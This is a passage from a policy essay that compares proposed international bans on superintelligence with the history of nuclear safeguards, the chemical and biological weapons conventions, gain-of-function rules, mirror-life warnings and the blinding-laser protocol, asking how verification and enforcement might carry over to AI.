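Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the nuclear comparison is misleading. They think confrontations over superintelligence could be more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because the rules of engagement are far less clear. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas AI research advances through many small improvements, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Mutual assured destruction also lets a government wait until the other side has attacked, but a government that relied on MAIM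 would have to act on a forecast.

The forum post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. This is too strong if taken literally, because every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose at random. The post's argument about miscalculation is more convincing, because in some equilibria states occasionally carry out sabotage, and each attack could escalate.

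Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage even without it, since none would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent superiority. The practical task is to add stabilising measures that turn these threats into deterrence. If they are right about how states behave, MAIM doesn't create the danger of attack, and critics should compare it with unregulated sabotage rather than peace.

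The stabilising measures involve the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described. To prevent an attack based on a false alarm, a government would have to show its rival how far its AI projects had advanced, which would also help the rival choose targets. It would also have to leave those projects open to sabotage. Yet every government has good reasons to protect its data centres from thieves, terrorists and foreign hackers, and doing so weakens the threat that keeps it from building superintelligence.

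## Historical cases: nuclear materials and weapons

In 1946 the United States put nuclear technology under special law because of the damage it could do. The Atomic Energy Act gave a new civilian commission ownership of all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and of nearly all the plants that could make them. Companies could mine uranium but needed a licence to sell the ore. The Act also made information about making bombs or bomb material secret from the moment anyone worked it out, even in a private laboratory. Anyone who passed it on in order to harm the United States could face execution.

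The US government could easily take ownership of the atomic industry because it had paid for it and already controlled it. Congress argued mainly about whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that this argument probably harmed efforts to reach an international agreement, because it hardened party divisions and took up the time of scientists who were campaigning on both issues. People who now want both a national ban on superintelligence and a treaty could face the same problem.

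### A plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee on international control of atomic energy under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, and David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led its technical advisers. In their March report, they assumed that inspections alone would not be enough as long as countries ran the dangerous plants themselves.

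The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for making bomb material. Countries could still run power reactors under the authority's licence and with its fuel. No country would be allowed its own enrichment plant, so an inspector who found one would not have to work out what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that none would have a great advantage if the scheme collapsed.

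The plan relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope (a form of the same element with a different atomic weight), so that the fuel could produce power but not readily explode. This did not work, and other scientists soon criticised the idea, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. The report also left open whether the United States would destroy its existing bombs or hand them to the United Nations.

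### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). His plan kept much of the report but left mining and refining to private companies. It also promised that violators would be punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, and that no country could veto the punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

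The two sides disagreed about who should go first. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources and have the United States give up its bombs only in the final stage. The United States could therefore have stopped partway, after learning a great deal and giving up little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium deposits and its scientific progress, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. All bombs would be destroyed within three months, and each country would punish its own violators.

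Timing is less of a problem for the draft treaties on superintelligence, because neither the United States nor China has a superintelligent system to give up. But MIRI's agreement would require both countries to register their chip clusters within 120 days, and the country that had hidden more clusters would lose more by reporting them honestly.

Inspections were the second obstacle. Any monitoring good enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to bomb, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman later modelled. Soviet fears of an attack had some basis. Several American generals favoured war before the Soviet Union could build a bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or lose its atomic plants. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was sympathetic to pacifism, wanted the United States to threaten war. Zaidi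 and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States never attacked. The public was tired of war, planners did not know where the Soviet plants were, the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and the Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe in response.

The third dispute was about the veto. Baruch wanted to stop the Soviet Union from using its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment. Acheson and Wallace saw that this made little practical difference. If a great power broke the agreement, the others could go to war without the council's permission, and no voting rule would make that safe. But Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he could hardly compromise. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for his plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a rejection.

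Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Secrecy made it harder for them to judge even their own position. One war plan of January 1946 was based on an arsenal of 196 bombs when the United States had about seven. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

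Several causes were each enough to defeat the Baruch Plan, so its failure cannot show which of them would defeat a treaty on AI. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty and recommends that future agreements make doing so easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Later events support this second lesson, because the system states eventually accepted was much weaker than the one Baruch proposed.

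### How nuclear safeguards work

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 persuaded many leaders that they needed an agreement on nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is a bargain. The five states that already had nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any, in return for access to civil nuclear technology. They also had to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check their nuclear material.

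The treaty concentrates on nuclear material because it is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosion. Power reactors usually need 3 to 5 per cent and weapons about 90 per cent, and the same centrifuges can produce both. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it chemically.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the process. A state first declares its nuclear facilities, their design and the material in each. Inspectors visit to compare the plans with the building, count and weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for a laboratory. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. They then check whether the accounts balance:

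material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A large discrepancy in nuclear material accounts suggests theft or diversion, but measurement errors can also produce one. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its accounts could be out by 80 kg, enough for several bombs, even if nobody is cheating. Inspectors therefore also need cameras and seals.

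Inspectors cannot test every container carefully, so they make rough checks on many containers to find any that have been emptied, and precise tests on a random sample to detect small thefts spread across many. If a state has taken a little plutonium from a tenth of the cans in a large stock, testing 22 cans at random gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that is short. The IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent for the most sensitive material.

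The IAEA bases the amount of nuclear material that inspectors must be able to detect on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". How soon they must detect it depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming that everything else was ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Usual interval between inspections |
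|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium; 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds or in unused mixed fuel | 8 kg; 25 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 8 kg; 25 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

A state with the metal could therefore finish the parts before the next monthly visit. The threshold quantities are also set high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium instead of 8. Using that figure would require about twice as many inspections, which the agency could not easily afford. The agency accepted the original values in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy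 of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Even this well-known threshold therefore depends partly on budget, although physics limits how far wrong it can be.

Supplier countries supplemented the Non-Proliferation Treaty with export controls. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on control lists. Members export reactors, centrifuges and other specifically nuclear items only if the buyer accepts safeguards. A later list covers dual-use goods such as special steels and vacuum pumps. The lists slow secret weapons programmes, and attempts to evade them can alert intelligence agencies.

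### Iraq and the problem of secret sites

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started running. The Security Council condemned the attack. The strike removed one possible source of plutonium, but Iraq responded with a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. Scholars still disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or encouraged one.

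Inspectors discovered how close Iraq had come to building a nuclear weapon only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers. One of Iraq's methods for enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used and the United States had since abandoned as inefficient. Suppliers watching for centrifuge parts could easily miss it. Iraq had done some of the work in undeclared buildings at a site that the IAEA regularly inspected.

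The agency had done roughly what governments had asked of it. Its standard agreements were meant to verify declared material, and negotiators had expected intelligence services to find anything else. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that requires states that join to declare more, including uranium mines and centrifuge factories. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, take samples anywhere else in the country. Enriching uranium leaves microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up, so a cloth wiped over a wall can reveal work that ended years earlier.

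The agency still cannot search comprehensively for secret plants on its own. Baker concludes that it depends on tips from national intelligence services, which it can then check in a way that other governments will believe. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the protocol was in force in 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements, and that the IAEA could confirm for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use.

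### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa built six nuclear weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), using uranium it had enriched itself. It dismantled them as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. Inspectors then went through years of production records to check that it had declared all its bomb material. Their work shows that accounting for nuclear material can confirm disarmament when a government wants to prove it. But inspectors did not force South Africa to disarm, and foreign pressure was only one reason it did.

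North Korea is the clearest failure of enforcement, because inspectors found as early as 1992 that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused them access to two suspect sites and threatened to leave the NPT. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, but a war could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery, so the administration negotiated a freeze instead. The deal broke down in 2002, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

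The Security Council has imposed sanctions ever since, yet North Korea now has dozens of nuclear weapons. In 2024, Russia used its veto to end the work of the UN experts who monitored those sanctions. Verification worked in this case, but nobody was willing to accept the consequences of stopping a country that could retaliate.

### Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to keep only a small stock, and to accept the Additional Protocol and other inspections. The enrichment limit was less strict than it sounds, because the early stages of enrichment take the most work. Enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent takes well over half the work needed to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons, and enriching it to 60 per cent takes more than 95 per cent of that work.

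Iran kept to the deal's main limits until the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021. The IAEA estimated that it had 440.9 kg at that level by June 2025. That stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The attacks badly damaged the enrichment plants but also ended most inspections. According to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026), Iran had just told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began, but they have never seen it.

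UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through an unusual rule in the 2015 nuclear deal. Once Britain, France and Germany complained of a breach, sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto could restore sanctions but not block them. However, Russia and China called the move invalid, and sanctions do much less harm if major trading partners ignore them.

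A second war began on 28 February 2026. News' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026) reports that in June, 21 of the 35 members of the IAEA's board voted to demand information and access from Iran. In September, 23 members voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'* predicted that little would come of the referral because Russia and China have vetoes. Iran's ambassador said the air strikes had made inspections impossible.

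By mid-November inspectors had returned only once, to the Bushehr power station in September, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran told the IAEA that other inspections could not resume while the United States was threatening to attack. In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors knew how much highly enriched uranium there was before the strikes, but seventeen months later they did not know where it was, though this does not prove that Iran is building a bomb.

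In 2007 Israel also destroyed a Syrian site that the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been a secret reactor, and Syria is not known to have built another. Strikes seem to work best against a single plant that a country cannot easily replace. They work poorly against movable material or skills that survive the attack.

### What carries over to AI

Plutonium is scarce, radioactive and impossible to copy. The most advanced AI chips are also scarce, because few factories can make them, and they are easier to count than plutonium powder inside a plant's pipes. Serial numbers and seals could help inspectors track them. A trained model, however, is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Accounts would then show no shortage, as they eventually would if someone stole 8 kg of plutonium.

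Inspectors can learn little about how chips have been used from even a perfect count of them. Plutonium that a state uses in a bomb is missing from its store, but a chip can spend a month on a forbidden training run and still be in its rack when the inspector arrives. The run would also leave no particles on the walls, as work with nuclear material can. Inspectors of AI would therefore need records of how chips were used as well as where they were.

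The plutonium threshold has also been more stable than MIRI expects a computing threshold to be. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and the designer's skill, and 8 kg has remained a workable figure for almost fifty years. If plutonium requirements fell as quickly as MIRI expects computing requirements to fall, the significant quantity would drop from 8 kg to about 100 grams in four years.

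A nuclear test can reveal a weapons programme, and a worldwide network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's tests. There is no comparable signal when a training run produces a dangerous model. This difference is limited, though, because a country can build nuclear weapons without a confirmed test, as South Africa did. The evidence that Hiroshima's destruction gave negotiators in 1946 is harder to replace, because the case against superintelligence still rests largely on argument.

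Zaidi and Dafoe also stress a difference in ownership. In 1946 the American government owned the atomic industry, and civil nuclear power did not yet exist. AI companies already have products, customers and shareholders, so they and their users would lose far more from a ban. Safeguards are still possible under private ownership. Congress let companies build reactors under licence from 1954, and states that accept IAEA inspections must make their private operators keep accounts of their nuclear material.

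Baker thinks the main lessons carry over despite these differences. He considers only training runs that need thousands of specialised chips, and only whether states could verify an agreement, not whether they would want one. He argues that preparation could reduce each foreseeable problem to one that nuclear negotiators solved.

- **Secrecy:** Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear power plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear missiles were. Data centres should be no more sensitive, provided that engineers can develop ways to check chips without exposing the data and models on them.
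- **Cost:** In Baker's rough estimate, inspecting large data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Restrictions on the chips themselves could cost more, unless research makes them cheap.
- **Precedent:** Strong inspection systems grew out of weak ones. Nuclear safeguards began with research reactors and later spread to all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones.

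The treaties between the superpowers are a closer precedent than the NPT for an agreement between the United States and China, because the NPT never required the five recognised nuclear powers to disarm under inspection. Under the later superpower treaties, each side declared its missiles and bombers and let the other make between 10 and 28 inspections a year, in which inspectors mostly counted and used tape measures. Baker finds only one accusation of a serious secret breach, when the United States said that Russia had tested a banned missile. But missiles are large, and each side could keep enough of them to deter the other, whereas a ban on superintelligence would leave neither side with that protection.

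Baker also reports that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have no known major failures. This record is encouraging but limited, because no state is known to have built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while the Additional Protocol was in force. The protocol was designed to help detect such plants, and this ability has hardly been tested.

His argument is most convincing on precedent. Governments can start with modest inspections of data centres, learn how to protect secrets and add powers later. But nuclear safeguards improved largely through failure. The Additional Protocol exists because inspectors missed Iraq's programme, and they had time to correct the mistake because Iraq had not finished a bomb. Even North Korea's success in building one did not end the NPT or kill millions of people. A gradual approach to AI could work the same way only if early failures involve systems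 that people can still control.

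## Historical cases: chemical weapons, biological weapons and hazardous research

Nuclear weapons are easier to inspect for than biological or chemical weapons because every nuclear bomb needs scarce material. By contrast, a few cells of a deadly germ can multiply into tonnes, and one ingredient of mustard gas is also used to make ink. Governments therefore had to define biological and chemical weapons partly by purpose in order to ban them. They made very different arrangements for checking compliance with the two bans.

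### A ban without inspectors

Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Members may not develop, make or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that peaceful purposes cannot justify. This general purpose criterion doesn't depend on a list, so it covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972. But the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

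The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its weapons programme. From the mid-1970s it did much of the work in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but outside scientists could confirm it only in the 1990s, when they showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Britain, Russia and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits soon ended, largely because Russia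 kept its military laboratories closed.

Inspectors might not have caught the programme either. Vaccine factories and germ-weapons factories use the same fermenters, and a state that can grow a germ in days needs no stockpile for inspectors to find. From 1995 to 2001 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The talks required consensus, and they collapsed after the United States rejected the protocol in July 2001. It argued that the protocol was too weak to expose a cheat but intrusive enough to endanger the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. This was the worst form of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between detecting cheating and protecting secrets.

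### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans members from developing, making, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they own. Its general purpose criterion covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and three schedules of chemicals that guide inspections.

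| | Examples | Peaceful uses | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Some, such as inks and dyes | Plants declare amounts above 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical; inspections start at ten times those amounts |
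| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale industry | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year; inspections start above 200 tonnes |

Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They were supposed to destroy these stocks by 2007, or by 2012 with an extension. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline. Other members tolerated the delays because inspectors could see the stocks shrinking. No other treaty has eliminated so large a declared arsenal under inspection, although most of those states had already decided they could do without the weapons.

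In September 2017, Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, but it had never declared any Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. In March 2018, someone poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

### Syria and the inspection nobody requests

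Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy within about a year. But its forces went on using chemical weapons. In 2020 investigators found reasonable grounds to blame the Syrian air force for attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the OPCW's secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. In 2021 members imposed the mild penalty of suspending Syria's voting rights.

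Some of the attacks used chlorine, which is on none of the schedules because the world needs it to treat water and make plastics. These attacks were still illegal, since the purpose test covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon. But the schedules list targets for routine inspection, so they could not have helped anyone prevent attacks with chlorine.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections to find hidden weapons. Under Article IX, members should first try to resolve their doubts by consultation, but they may request an inspection without doing so. The inspected state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if 31 members vote against it within twelve hours. MIRI's draft, by contrast, requires consensus for an inspection from a council that includes the United States and China.

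Although this rule is much stronger, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States did not request one when it accused Iran of breaching the convention, nor did Cuba when it accused the United States. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the attack on Douma in April 2018, instead of bombing Syrian sites a week later. A government may hesitate because a request could expose its intelligence sources, invite a retaliatory request, or make the suspect look innocent if inspectors find nothing. The possibility of an inspection may still deter some states from cheating, but nobody can measure how many.

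The procedure would also need changes before inspectors could use it on a data centre. It allows the inspected state to cover equipment and log off its computers to protect unrelated secrets. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take samples under these conditions, but inspectors at a data centre would learn very little with the computers logged off.

### Control lists and purpose tests

In November 2019 the convention's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, 27 years after a Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the Novichok programme. It was the first time they had changed any of the schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok, which the OPCW found was not on the new list.

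Poisoning Navalny with an unlisted agent was as illegal as using a listed one, because the purpose test covers both. The purpose test determines what is illegal, while the schedules set out what companies must report and inspectors routinely check. An outdated list therefore makes violations harder to detect but does not make them legal.

A law on AI precursors could likewise combine a broad ban on work towards superintelligence with thresholds for chips and training runs, which inspectors would use to decide where to look. A technical body would need to revise those thresholds far more often than chemists revised theirs, because training keeps getting cheaper.

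The chemical schedules fit AI less well in other respects. They set controls partly by how useful a chemical is in peacetime. By that measure AI chips resemble phosgene, which companies may make by the tonne if they declare it. No obvious AI precursor has as little peaceful use as sarin, since even skill at breaking into networks helps defenders. A ban on large training runs would therefore treat a widely useful activity as the convention treats a nerve agent, and its supporters would have to justify it by the scale of the harm alone.

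Quantity is useful evidence of purpose in chemistry. A laboratory can explain having a gram of sarin but not a tonne. Similarly, a hospital that used 10^26 operations to train a model for reading X-rays would need to explain why it used so much. But a company that sells a general-purpose assistant can give an innocent reason for almost any amount of computation, since its customers want the most capable model available.

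A larger problem is that a purpose test assumes the danger comes from bad purposes. The extinction argument is mostly about developers who want to cure diseases or make money and lose control of what they build. A rule that allowed superintelligence for peaceful purposes would allow what its supporters fear. This is why the British draft makes recklessness an offence and treats automated AI research as an accelerant whatever its benefits. The draft has to ban the work itself, as some rules on hazardous biology do.

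### Asilomar and gain-of-function research

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments that spliced genes from different organisms, because the results might spread disease or cancer. The Asilomar meeting of February 1975 replaced most of this moratorium with safety rules matched to the risk. Low-risk work could proceed in an ordinary laboratory, riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and the most dangerous experiments had to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not occur.

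Asilomar gave biologists time to learn. They could start with harmless experiments, see what happened and adjust. Like nuclear safeguards, this approach works only if people can correct early mistakes.

The dispute over gain-of-function research lasted much longer. *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, defines the term as any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes often occur naturally. The controversial research makes dangerous germs more dangerous in order to study them. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza and the SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, but the NIH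 later exempted about half of them. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of individual projects.

President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025 and ordered a new policy within 120 days, but it took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier rules relied on a limited list of germs, whereas the new policy focuses on potential consequences. American officials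 have therefore moved from a list to something closer to a purpose test, though it also covers accidents.

Scientists must classify their own work under the policy. If the work might meet the definition, an independent board reviews it before any federal agency can fund it. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work is harmless. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until the new system is working.

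The policy has two large gaps. It does not forbid privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money; the government says doing so would need a new statute. It also does not restrict most purely computational work, including the design of new germs, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern". Funding gives the federal government power over biology because it pays for so much of the research, but it would have far less power over the leading AI companies, which have private investors and customers.

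Some infectious disease experts object that the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks, as Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports. AI safety researchers face a similar conflict, because they may need to study dangerous capabilities to defend against them. The biologists' experience suggests that exemptions will follow any broad pause and that people will argue about them.

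### Mirror life

Many molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. Proteins in all known organisms use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses a right-handed sugar. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. In the worst case it would spread irreversibly through soil, crops, animals and people.

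Biologists were interested in making mirror bacteria until recently. Stephen Ornes's article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a meeting in February 2019 at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose them as a strong candidate for funding by the US National Science Foundation. That year, Ornes reports, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began paying for research into biosecurity risks, including mirror life.

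In December 2024, 38 scientists asked in *Science* that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe, and published a 299-page technical report with their warning. Several of them had once hoped to make mirror organisms themselves (The Straits Times, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*). Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, report that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agree, and that a German government advisory committee independently supported the main findings. At later meetings, hundreds of scientists, policymakers and others agreed that safeguards were needed.

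Scientists do not all agree on how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would survive poorly. The US National Academies report that views vary and that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking. As with superintelligence, nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle the question. The case for danger is still more specific for mirror bacteria than for superintelligence, because immunologists can already test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules.

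As of November 2026, nobody had made a mirror organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) says that doing so is perhaps 10 to 30 years away. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion could shorten that time. They know of nobody pursuing that goal, and scientists involved in the warning made a similar statement in Think Global Health. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) notes that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, and suggests that some scientists may still try.

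Few binding rules apply to any of these people. The scientists' declarations are voluntary, and no treaty specifically forbids mirror life. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but not one made out of curiosity or to manufacture drugs. The clearest government rule is in a footnote to the American policy of July 2026, which counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. The rule applies only to federally funded work. Three days after the NIH announced that policy, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had "not yet articulated policy responses".

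Cuéllar and colleagues want public and private funders to promise not to pay for such work, and then governments to regulate it. An international group that includes Chinese scientists is drafting recommendations, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. Its members have to decide where research should stop. Mirror proteins could make useful drugs that last longer in the body, and chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. The National Academies mention a mirror ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, as a possible red line because it might lead to self-replication. The American footnote mentions only organisms, so it may not cover making a mirror ribosome.

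Like superintelligence, mirror life is a hypothetical danger that might kill people everywhere, and its opponents want to stop it before anyone can test whether it would. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues think that governments cannot wait and adapt, because there are few reliable early warnings and it may already be too late once someone first succeeds. They recommend that the United States work with China first and promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects someone else of trying.

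That promise is sensible because a government would gain almost nothing from having a mirror bacterium. In prisoner's dilemma terms, T is lower than R, so a government loses nothing by holding back alone. Anyone who thinks they can control superintelligence, however, expects enormous wealth and military power from it. The personal blog post *Nuclear Before Trinity* (2026) makes a related point about Asilomar. Gene-splicing offered great benefits and biologists soon resumed it, whereas mirror organisms offer marginal benefits and a ban on them might have to be permanent. AI is strongly tempting, as gene-splicing was, and its critics consider its danger as final as that of mirror life.

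The restraint has not faced a hard test either, because scientists have given up something they could not yet do, with little harm to their careers. That test will come if a company can make mirror cells cheaply and claims it can contain them. John Glass, one of the scientists who issued the warning, already imagines a drug company making that claim, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

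### Blinding lasers

States have also banned a weapon before any army was known to have used it in war. By the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and a Chinese company had put a portable one on the market. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol that forbids the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. That month the United States cancelled a portable laser weapon of its own. There has been no confirmed battlefield use of a blinding laser since.

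The ban is narrow, and armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors. The protocol does not cover blindness that these uses cause by accident. It has no inspectors and does not explicitly forbid development. Commanders gave up a cruel weapon of limited value when they had other ways to disable an enemy. The case shows that states can ban a weapon before it causes a disaster, but a ban on large training runs would take away something that companies and armies want much more.

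### Is AI more like biology?

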